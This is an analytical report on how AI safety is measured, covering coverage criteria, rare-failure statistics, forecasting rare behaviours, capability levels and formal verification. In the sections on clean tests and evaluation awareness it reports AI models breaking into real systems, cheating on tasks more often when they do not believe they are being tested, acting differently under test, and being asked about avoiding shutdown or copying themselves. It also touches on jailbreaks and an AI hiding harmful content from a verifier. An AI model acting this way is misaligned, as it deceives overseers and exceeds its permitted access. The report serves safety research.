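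Benchmark suites are collections of test questions or tasks, and their scores are easy to mistake for measures of coverage. A model that refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests scores 99 per cent, but the score gives no information about requests missing from the set. Many of the 1,000 may also be rewordings of one another. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that safety testing relies largely on such fixed sets, with no principled way to assess how complete they are.

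Some researchers have returned to measuring neuron coverage. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on five language models, from families that include BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs designed to cause errors raised coverage by only 0.32 per cent more than inputs with random noise, so the extra coverage came mostly from the inputs being new, whether or not they caused a failure. Using coverage to guide the search for attacks increased the number of successful ones by less than 5 per cent.

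The criteria did better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 configurations, coverage correctly reflected how widely the inputs varied, and in 30 of 33 it reflected how many categories they came from. Ren and colleagues still question whether measuring coverage is worth the computation it requires on large models, since a developer can often count categories directly.

Wei and colleagues tried to find a more meaningful denominator inside the model. They feed it a small calibration set of harmful prompts and record its hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at a chosen layer. A statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the main directions in which these hidden states vary. For a new prompt x, the activation of direction j is

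fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ is the average hidden state over the calibration set, and vⱼ is the direction. RACC, their set of six criteria, measures how well a group of tests activates these directions, separately and in combination. In their experiments, RACC rewarded effective jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training, and largely ignored harmless prompts and rewordings. The neuron-based criteria did not make this distinction.

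This is an improvement, because a useful measure should not rise when a tester asks the same question in new words. But the denominator still comes from the calibration set. If that set contains no prompts about sabotage by an AI agent, the score may not reflect the omission. The method could also undervalue a harmful request that the model fails to represent as harmful, a case testers especially want to find.

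### From measured claims to useful ones

Bloomfield and Rushby write that AI evaluation needs theories to go "from something measured to something useful". Each kind of coverage depends on a different missing link:

| Measured claim | Useful claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The tests activated 90% of neurons | Few faults remain | Activating a neuron tends to reveal its faults |
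| The car passed every listed scenario | The car is safe within its operating limits | The list includes every important hazard, and small changes in speed or distance do not matter |
| The model refused 99% of the requests in a benchmark | The model reliably refuses harmful requests | The benchmark resembles what attackers will send |
| The prompts activated every direction in RACC | Testers have tried every kind of harmful request | The calibration set includes every kind |

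The evidence from 2019 and 2020 counts strongly against the first link. Car engineers can at least investigate theirs by comparing the list with new crash reports and by testing at speeds between those they have tried. The two links for language models are harder to check because attackers adapt and people keep finding new uses for the models.

Even if testers checked a model in every situation on a complete list, they might not learn how it behaves when those situations arise in use, because a model that recognises a test could behave differently during it.

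### Using coverage to find gaps

Low coverage can be informative even when high coverage is not. If the tests for the landing-gear warning never press the button, an engineer knows exactly what test to add. Aviation uses coverage this way, to find gaps in tests that engineers wrote for other reasons.

A language-model developer could do the same with a denominator drawn from hazard analysis. Suppose an analysis of an AI agent lists ten hazards, and the agent can use eight tools and work in five languages, which makes 400 combinations. A set of 10,000 English prompts can cover at most 80 of them, and a grid of the combinations would show that at least 320 are untested.

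RACC may help within each cell by showing when hundreds of prompts are near-duplicates. Wei and colleagues use it to choose which tests to run first, which only requires that RACC rank tests sensibly. The developer should still base new prompts on the hazards and not tune them to raise the score. The grid gives a daily task and a once-a-year emergency one cell each, so the developer needs statistical testing to estimate how often the model will fail in use.

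## Showing that catastrophic failures are rare

The safety target for a large civil aircraft is that each kind of catastrophic failure must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can observe a rate that low in a test programme. Developers of language models have the same difficulty even with much less demanding targets, because people use the models so heavily.

The aviation target comes from a rough calculation. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance among them.

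Other technologies have different targets, depending on what people will accept. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people seem to tolerate deaths on the road more than deaths in aircraft or trains. They also cite a judgement that the tolerable risk of death from a self-driving car is a hundred times lower than from a human driver.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that n clean trials leave plausible, set that chance to 5 per cent:

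(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident after 300 trials without a failure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. If the rate were higher, a run that long without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

Showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of flying without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

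Cars have an easier target, but it is still hard to reach. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

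In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if all an engineer knows about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is roughly t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has about an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To justify a claim about a billion hours, the engineer needs either a test of about that length or very good reasons for confidence before the test begins.

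Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) rejects two possible ways around this. One is to extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix bugs, but that still takes far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write the same program, but their versions don't fail independently, because programmers find the same things difficult. If they did, two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together only once in ten billion hours. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

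In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

Aviation therefore relies mainly on other evidence. Engineers understand how the software works, trace it to requirements, and design the aircraft so that no single fault is catastrophic. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. The software standard DO-178C requires rigorous work but not a measured failure rate. No experiment has shown that this rigour produces a failure rate of one in a billion. The best evidence that it does is the industry's long service record, which a new kind of technology does not have.

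### A billion queries a day

Suppose a developer tries 100,000 test prompts on a language model and none produces a harmful answer. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 harmful answers a day if people send the model a billion queries a day. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the model has an even chance of handling another 100,000 queries without a harmful answer, and at a billion a day, people send that many in less than nine seconds.

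The developer would need three billion clean tests to be confident of less than one failure a day on average. How many failures are tolerable depends on how harmful each one is. A company could survive 30,000 rude replies a day, but the same number of usable sets of instructions for a weapon would be a disaster.

The rule of three gives the same weight to every answer without a failure, although some came closer to failure than others. Adaptive stress testing used near misses between aircraft to guide its search for failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses how close answers came to failure in a similar way, to predict failures that have not yet happened.

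A language model's output is partly random, so a model may refuse a prompt 99 times and answer it on the hundredth. The chance that a prompt produces a particular behaviour is the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.001 will almost certainly look harmless to a tester who tries it once.

Much of the risk in deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method forecasts how high the worst one will be among n prompts, using a test with far fewer:

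1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p.
3. For each score ψ, find S, the share of prompts that score at least that high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is 1/1,000 at the highest score and 2/1,000 at the next.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert that score back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

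The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel type, for which log S is almost straight at high scores. They justify this choice by a loose analogy with how models improve during training, so the evidence for it has to come from the accuracy of the forecasts.

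An invented example shows what the line implies. Say the worst of 100 prompts works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Ten times as many prompts shrank the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line every further tenfold increase shrinks it by a third again:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | The worst prompt works about once in |
|---|---|---|
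| 100 | 6 | 1,000,000 tries |
| 1,000 | 4 | 10,000 tries |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 460 tries |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 60 tries |

A developer who had tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen nothing but refusals.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 prompts for each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which lack the later training that makes a model an assistant. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes a single pass through the model. The forecasts started from 100 to 1,000 prompts.

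They also looked at misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up as, say, a sales or medical assistant. Under each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

For comparison, they made the same forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

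| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output from a single try of every prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The line is more accurate than the bell curve every time, but its average error is still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the worst-prompt forecasts came within a factor of ten. Given that average, the others must have missed by more than a factor of 100 on average. The line's forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve. A low forecast could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

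Accuracy was much better in a smaller, more realistic experiment. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many answers contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error fell to 0.17, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.5.

Forecasts this rough could not justify certifying a failure rate as low as one in a billion. They could still help a developer decide whether to strengthen a model's safeguards before release, when the only other evidence is that no test has failed.

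Jones and colleagues needed to check the answers, so their experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries means extrapolating by a factor of a million, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. That seems optimistic, because the line is drawn through ten points, and a different set of test prompts would have given different points.

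### When clean tests mislead

Both the rule of three and the forecasts assume independent trials. If a tester makes 100,000 prompts by rewording 1,000, and the wording makes no difference, the test has only 1,000 independent trials. At a billion queries a day, the rule's upper bound is then three million failures a day instead of 30,000. Failures in use are not independent either, since someone who finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can post it online for thousands of others to use.

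The test prompts must also resemble the prompts the model will receive in deployment. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their simulated deployment from the same source, and did not study what happens when the two differ. They suggest building tests from past queries or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model.

Changes to the system can also make earlier results out of date, as happened when Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in the aircraft's development. A language model changes with every round of training, and a product built on it changes whenever someone edits its instructions or gives it a new tool. Jones and colleagues propose continuing the forecasts during deployment, using real queries, which would help with changes in both systems and users.

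Finally, testers have to notice the failures. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A failure rate of four in 481 million would mean very little, because a model cannot break into an outside system it cannot reach, and the first stage of the scan found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts.

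### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, has become common. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, so only the tests it doesn't suspect provide evidence. If it suspected 96 per cent of 100,000 tests, only 4,000 would count. The rule of three would then allow up to 750,000 failures in a billion daily queries.

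The 96 per cent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 changes its behaviour when it suspects a test. A model can consider that it might be under test and then act as it would have anyway. Nor does the figure show that the model can tell tests from real use, because that depends on how often it has the same suspicion during ordinary work. A model that suspected a test everywhere might behave well everywhere. Statistical testing doesn't require a model to be unaware of tests, only to behave the same whether or not it suspects one, which some researchers call evaluation invariance.

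Anthropic has looked for cases in which a model's belief that it is being tested affects what it does. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored how strongly that activity connected the belief to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of the audit transcripts passed the threshold, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct a test result without knowing the direction of the error.

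Two experiments from November 2026 point in different directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when one added line described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but Fable 5.2's result is what a developer would see if a model behaved better when it believed it was being tested.

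*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared agents in safety tests with agents facing similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially. A false description of its purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

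The two findings may be compatible, because the line that peralice added told the model both that it was being tested and that the test measured behaviour. If a model's behaviour depends mainly on what it thinks a test is for, the results can be wrong in either direction. A model that guesses the purpose correctly may look safer than it is, while one that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

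Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

Developers are responding by collecting other kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which people or models try to provoke bad behaviour. Observing real use avoids part of the problem, but it depends on being able to see what a model is doing and why. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, reports that many properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

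### Integrity levels and capability levels

When engineers cannot measure a failure rate, they can still decide how rigorous development must be. They can do this by assigning an integrity level, a grade based on how bad a failure would be. DO-178C uses such grades for aircraft software. IEC 61508, a more general standard, covers most other safety systems that depend on programmable electronics, and it also sets a maximum failure rate for each of its four levels. For a system that works continuously, level 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 allows less than one in 100 million.

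AI companies also use levels. Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, basing them on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, but revised the policy in 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels. Google defines each one by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so.

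| Scheme | What sets the level | What a higher level calls for | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Consequences of a failure | More rigorous development and testing | None for the software itself |
| IEC 61508 | Amount of risk the system must remove | Stricter methods and more reliable equipment | Yes, for each level |
| AI Safety Levels | What the model is capable of | Stronger security and protection against misuse | None |
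| Critical Capability Levels | What the model is capable of | Stronger security and protection against misuse | None |

An aircraft engineer considers what would happen if the software failed, while the AI schemes are based on what could happen if the model succeeded at a harmful task. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places the model at CB-1, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The model falls short of CB-2, the level at which it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds.

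Grading by capability makes sense for weak models. A model with no useful information about pathogens cannot help anyone make one, however often its safeguards fail. In the same way, engineers who remove everything flammable from a compartment do not have to estimate how often a fire extinguisher will jam. Once a model passes the capability threshold, its safeguards have to work, so it matters how often they fail.

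Google's framework leaves that question to judgement, which Google acknowledges will often be partly subjective. The company weighs how effective its safeguards are, how widely it will deploy the model, how often related incidents have happened and what other public models can do. If other models are just as capable and have few safeguards, it considers the added risk of releasing its own likely to be low. An aircraft maker could not get a design approved by pointing out that a competitor's was equally dangerous. The reasoning suits information better, since people can get the same information from another model, but it lets the developer with the weakest safeguards lower the standard for the rest.

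### Putting numbers on AI risk

Some researchers have tried to estimate the risk numerically. In a 2025 pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate probabilities in a risk scenario using information from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Some estimates came from human experts and others from language models simulating experts.

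Such a model can make it easier to see how modest increases combine. If AI raised each of those four quantities by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high. Errors also multiply, so if each estimate were three times too high, the result would be 81 times too high.

One reason to be sceptical of estimates of catastrophic AI risk is that they rest mostly on opinion, because the events are new or have never happened. A nuclear engineer can look up how often a type of valve has stuck. Attackers also choose their methods and change them when a defence works, so their behaviour has no stable rate to measure. A model's benchmark score may be a poor guide to what a criminal could do with it.

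Safety engineers have had a similar argument. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, recalls that IEC 61508's approach of reducing a quantified risk to an acceptable level was new at the time. The prevailing practice had been to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong, which its critics considered an endless task. Finding every dangerous failure is no easier for AI, and most of the data needed to quantify the risk are missing.

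Anthropic mostly describes risk in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misalignment into claims with grades such as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "low". It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests have made it less certain. These grades avoid false precision, but they are hard to combine or check. One reader may take "somewhat unlikely" to mean 10 per cent and another 30. If a failure requires three independent events with that grade, the two readers' estimates of its probability will differ by a factor of 27.

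A numerical forecast is most useful when it can soon be checked against what happens. Waiting for a catastrophe is not an acceptable way to check a forecast, but lesser failures are common enough to count. A developer could publish a forecast of how many times per billion queries a model will give a prohibited answer, then report the actual count after release. At a billion queries a day, the developer would have the data within days. If the forecasts were repeatedly wrong about these milder failures, there would be little reason to trust the same method for the worst ones.

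## Formal guarantees and the Safeguarded AI programme

Searches, coverage measures and statistical tests all leave some situations untried. In formal verification, an engineer instead describes a system mathematically, states a property it must have, and proves that the property holds in every case the description allows. The proof applies whether or not the system is being tested, so it also removes the worry that a model will behave differently when it detects a test.

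### What a proof covers

A controller for a 100-litre water tank can serve as an example. Once a minute, it reads the water level. If the level is below 80 litres, it opens the inlet valve for the next minute, and otherwise it keeps the valve shut. An open valve lets in at most 10 litres a minute, and people may draw off any amount. The property to prove is that the tank never overflows.

Suppose the level L is at most 100 litres at one reading.

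- If L is below 80, the valve opens and the level can rise to at most L + 10, which is below 90.
- If L is 80 or more, the valve stays shut and the level cannot rise.

Either way, the level is still at most 100 at the next reading, and the same argument applies to the reading after that. The tank therefore never overflows, whatever level it starts from and however people use the water. The proof requires only a limit on how much water comes in, not a prediction of how much people use.

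The proof covers only this description of the tank and this property. If a plumber fits a wider pipe that lets in 25 litres a minute, the level can rise from 79 to 104 and overflow the tank, even though the proof is correct. A sensor that reads low could also cause an overflow. The property is also incomplete, since a controller that never opened the valve would satisfy it and leave the building without water.

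*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not cause the rover's landing software to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent.

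Within those limits, formal verification has a good record. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, describes a US military research programme whose verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter, withstood expert attackers. But verification took a lot of labour. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years.

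### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed giving advanced AI systems guarantees of this kind. They argued that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, and pointed out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
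- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which checks the AI against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

For the tank, the world model consists of the facts about the valve and the water, the specification is "never above 100 litres", and the certificate is the two-case argument. For a more complicated system, the guarantee might be a probability, such as a less than 1 per cent chance that a temperature exceeds its limit.

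Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which produces a proof short enough for people to read and check. Automated red-teaming is level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can at least calculate how much it has left unchecked.

Each of the AI's outputs would have to pass the verifier's check before it was used, so nobody would need to understand how the AI had arrived at it. During operation, a monitor would look for signs that the world model was wrong, and a simpler backup system would take over if the monitor found any.

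The monitor matters because errors in the world model limit what a proof is worth. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million per second, the guarantee holds for an hour with a probability of at least 99.6 per cent, and for a day with at least 92 per cent. Over a year the bound is practically zero, so the proof guarantees almost nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period and then verifying it again.

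Engineers cannot prove a value for ε within the model, because ε measures how often the model is wrong. They could estimate it by observation, but as with any rare failure, this would take too long. By the rule of three, a 99.9 per cent guarantee for one year would require about 3,000 years of observation without an error in the model.

### ARIA's £59 million programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds high-risk research, put £59 million behind this idea. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, called the checking component a "gatekeeper" and planned three areas of work, each meant to answer a common doubt:

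| Area | Doubt | Planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A language and tools for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | A trained controller with proven safety bounds that outperforms uncertified ones |
| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | A working deployment, for example in balancing an electricity grid |

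Dalrymple also hoped to change how countries compete over AI. If research could make the approach work within about 15 years, and the approach yielded more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way, governments might find it rational to agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

By April 2025 the applications area had nine research teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). For the machine-learning area, ARIA planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant to build the specialised AI. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* set a deadline of 1 October for applications.

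ARIA stopped the selection before awarding the grant. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded expectations, and that general-purpose AI would probably soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop. This made a dedicated team worth much less. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", Dalrymple quickly agreed.

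ARIA later also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a different reason for this. The programme had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to provide access to powerful AI than an open chat interface. This depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA thinks events have ruled out.

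Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. Her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. The tools are meant to verify software and hardware first, and later "cyber-physical" systems, such as power grids, in which software controls physical equipment. The thesis also states that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

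ARIA never ran the £18 million project, so these decisions leave open whether a frontier model can become a controller with proven safety bounds. The agency says its conviction in the programme's vision is unchanged. Rapid progress in AI helped the technical plan by making proofs easier to produce, but it hurt the political plan because companies released powerful models before anyone had built a gatekeeper for them. The programme now aims mainly to protect the systems that AI might attack, which is useful but leaves the AI itself unverified.

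ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects and given them £22 million. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Under the terms Ammann described for the call, teams work in eight-week sprints, and independent attackers test each sprint's output. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

### Objections and replies

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the proposal as an exception to the weak methods they see elsewhere in AI safety, but they say it addresses only three of the eight steps in the traditional process: describing the environment, writing safety requirements, and verification. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, requirements validation or the assurance case, which they call the "most important, difficult, and failure-prone" parts. They acknowledge that these steps may be implicit.

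This gap is serious because they trace the failures of modern aircraft to requirements validation and none to verification. But aviation's record on verification comes from software that engineers understand. Nobody can verify a large neural network to that standard, so a new method of verification would be more useful for AI than for aviation. The 2026 thesis also partly addresses the missing steps, with funding for tools that help people state their requirements and that expose edge cases and hidden assumptions, but it does not make hazard analysis a separate step.

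Other critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because its supporters must now show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

The disagreement is clearest over machines that make DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that a requested sequence has an acceptably low risk of harmful use. Dickson replies that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

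*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, argues that a model can be useful without being exact. To rule out infection by a virus, the paper suggests checking every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, it cannot infect a person. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would err on the side of caution. The tank proof was cautious in the same way, because it allowed for any amount of water use.

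That is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but it still requires reliable predictions of how proteins interact. It also replaces "harmful" with "able to enter a human cell", so a virus that destroyed the world's wheat would pass.

Dickson also objects that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe, now ARIA's science and technology lead for the programme, replies that the specification can contain probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on a zero failure rate. He is right about the 2024 paper, which explicitly allows upper bounds on the chance of harm.

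Another reply is to choose narrower domains. The defence recommends the approach for fields with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and does not present it as promising for chatbots. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader asks how to specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, and what share of valuable work would remain if people used AI only where they could verify it. Nobody has given a good estimate of that share, which largely determines whether the approach could make frontier AI safe or only some of its products.

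A very capable AI might also hide something harmful in an answer that passes the check. The defence proposes proving that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline. This would work for a calculation with a single solution, but a request for a computer program has many acceptable answers. For such cases, the defence suggests limiting how much information the AI's choice of answer can carry.

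### Choosing what to prove

The labour of writing proofs used to be one of the strongest practical objections, but that objection has weakened quickly. Ammann reports that in 2025 ordinary AI models produced verified code for 27 to 82 per cent of a set of more than 12,000 specifications, depending on the proof language. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

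Mathematicians could trust a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading every line. They would have to trust the program that checks the proof and confirm that the statement it proves is the Riemann hypothesis. They can confirm this because the hypothesis is short and they agree on what it means. Nobody has an agreed mathematical version of "This AI will not harm anyone," even though that statement is also short.

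Even for ordinary software, proving a simple property can leave a lot unverified. Earlier in 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, in Lean. They proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. A program that did no compression would also have that property. The property also doesn't cover what happens when an attacker supplies a corrupt file that no compressor produced.

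An engineer would probably notice if a compressor didn't compress. Gaps in a specification are more dangerous when a capable AI searches for any plan that satisfies it, because the AI may find gaps that people overlooked. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A measurable proxy for harm may match people's judgement well in normal situations but stop doing so once an AI optimises for it.

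Engineers can sometimes avoid the hardest definitions by specifying how the whole system must behave. For example, they can require a car to keep a certain distance from everything around it, even though they have no formula for recognising a pedestrian correctly. This works for collisions because distance is measurable, but it offers little help with an AI that advises a patient or negotiates a contract.

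According to Ammann's thesis, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA therefore funds research on how people can audit both, and on how the people a system affects can have a say in them. Someone still has to decide, for example, how large a risk of a blackout is acceptable in exchange for cheaper electricity.

### Behaviour documents as specifications

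AI companies mostly describe what they want in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains the company's aims and reasons. It relies heavily on the model's judgement, but includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec gives more attention to whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's rules override a developer's, which override a user's. The document illustrates many rules with examples of good and bad replies.

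Some rules of the kinds that appear in these documents, or that developers add for their own products, are much easier to check than others:

| Rule | What a developer can check |
|---|---|
| Never send a payment without approval | A program can block every payment that lacks approval |
| Follow the developer when a user's instructions conflict | Testers can create conflicts and count how often the model obeys the right party |
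| Never give serious help with a weapon of mass destruction | Experts or a second model can grade a sample of answers, with some disagreement over borderline cases |
| Weigh the benefits of a request against its possible harms | Graders can judge whether an answer seems reasonable, but there may be no single right one |
| Behave the same whether or not anyone is watching | Testers can vary what the model believes about being watched, but cannot be sure that it believes them |

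Only the payment rule allows anything like a guarantee, and only if the program controls every route by which the model could send money. For the other rules, a developer has to rely on samples of the model's behaviour, which can miss rare failures and may be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested.

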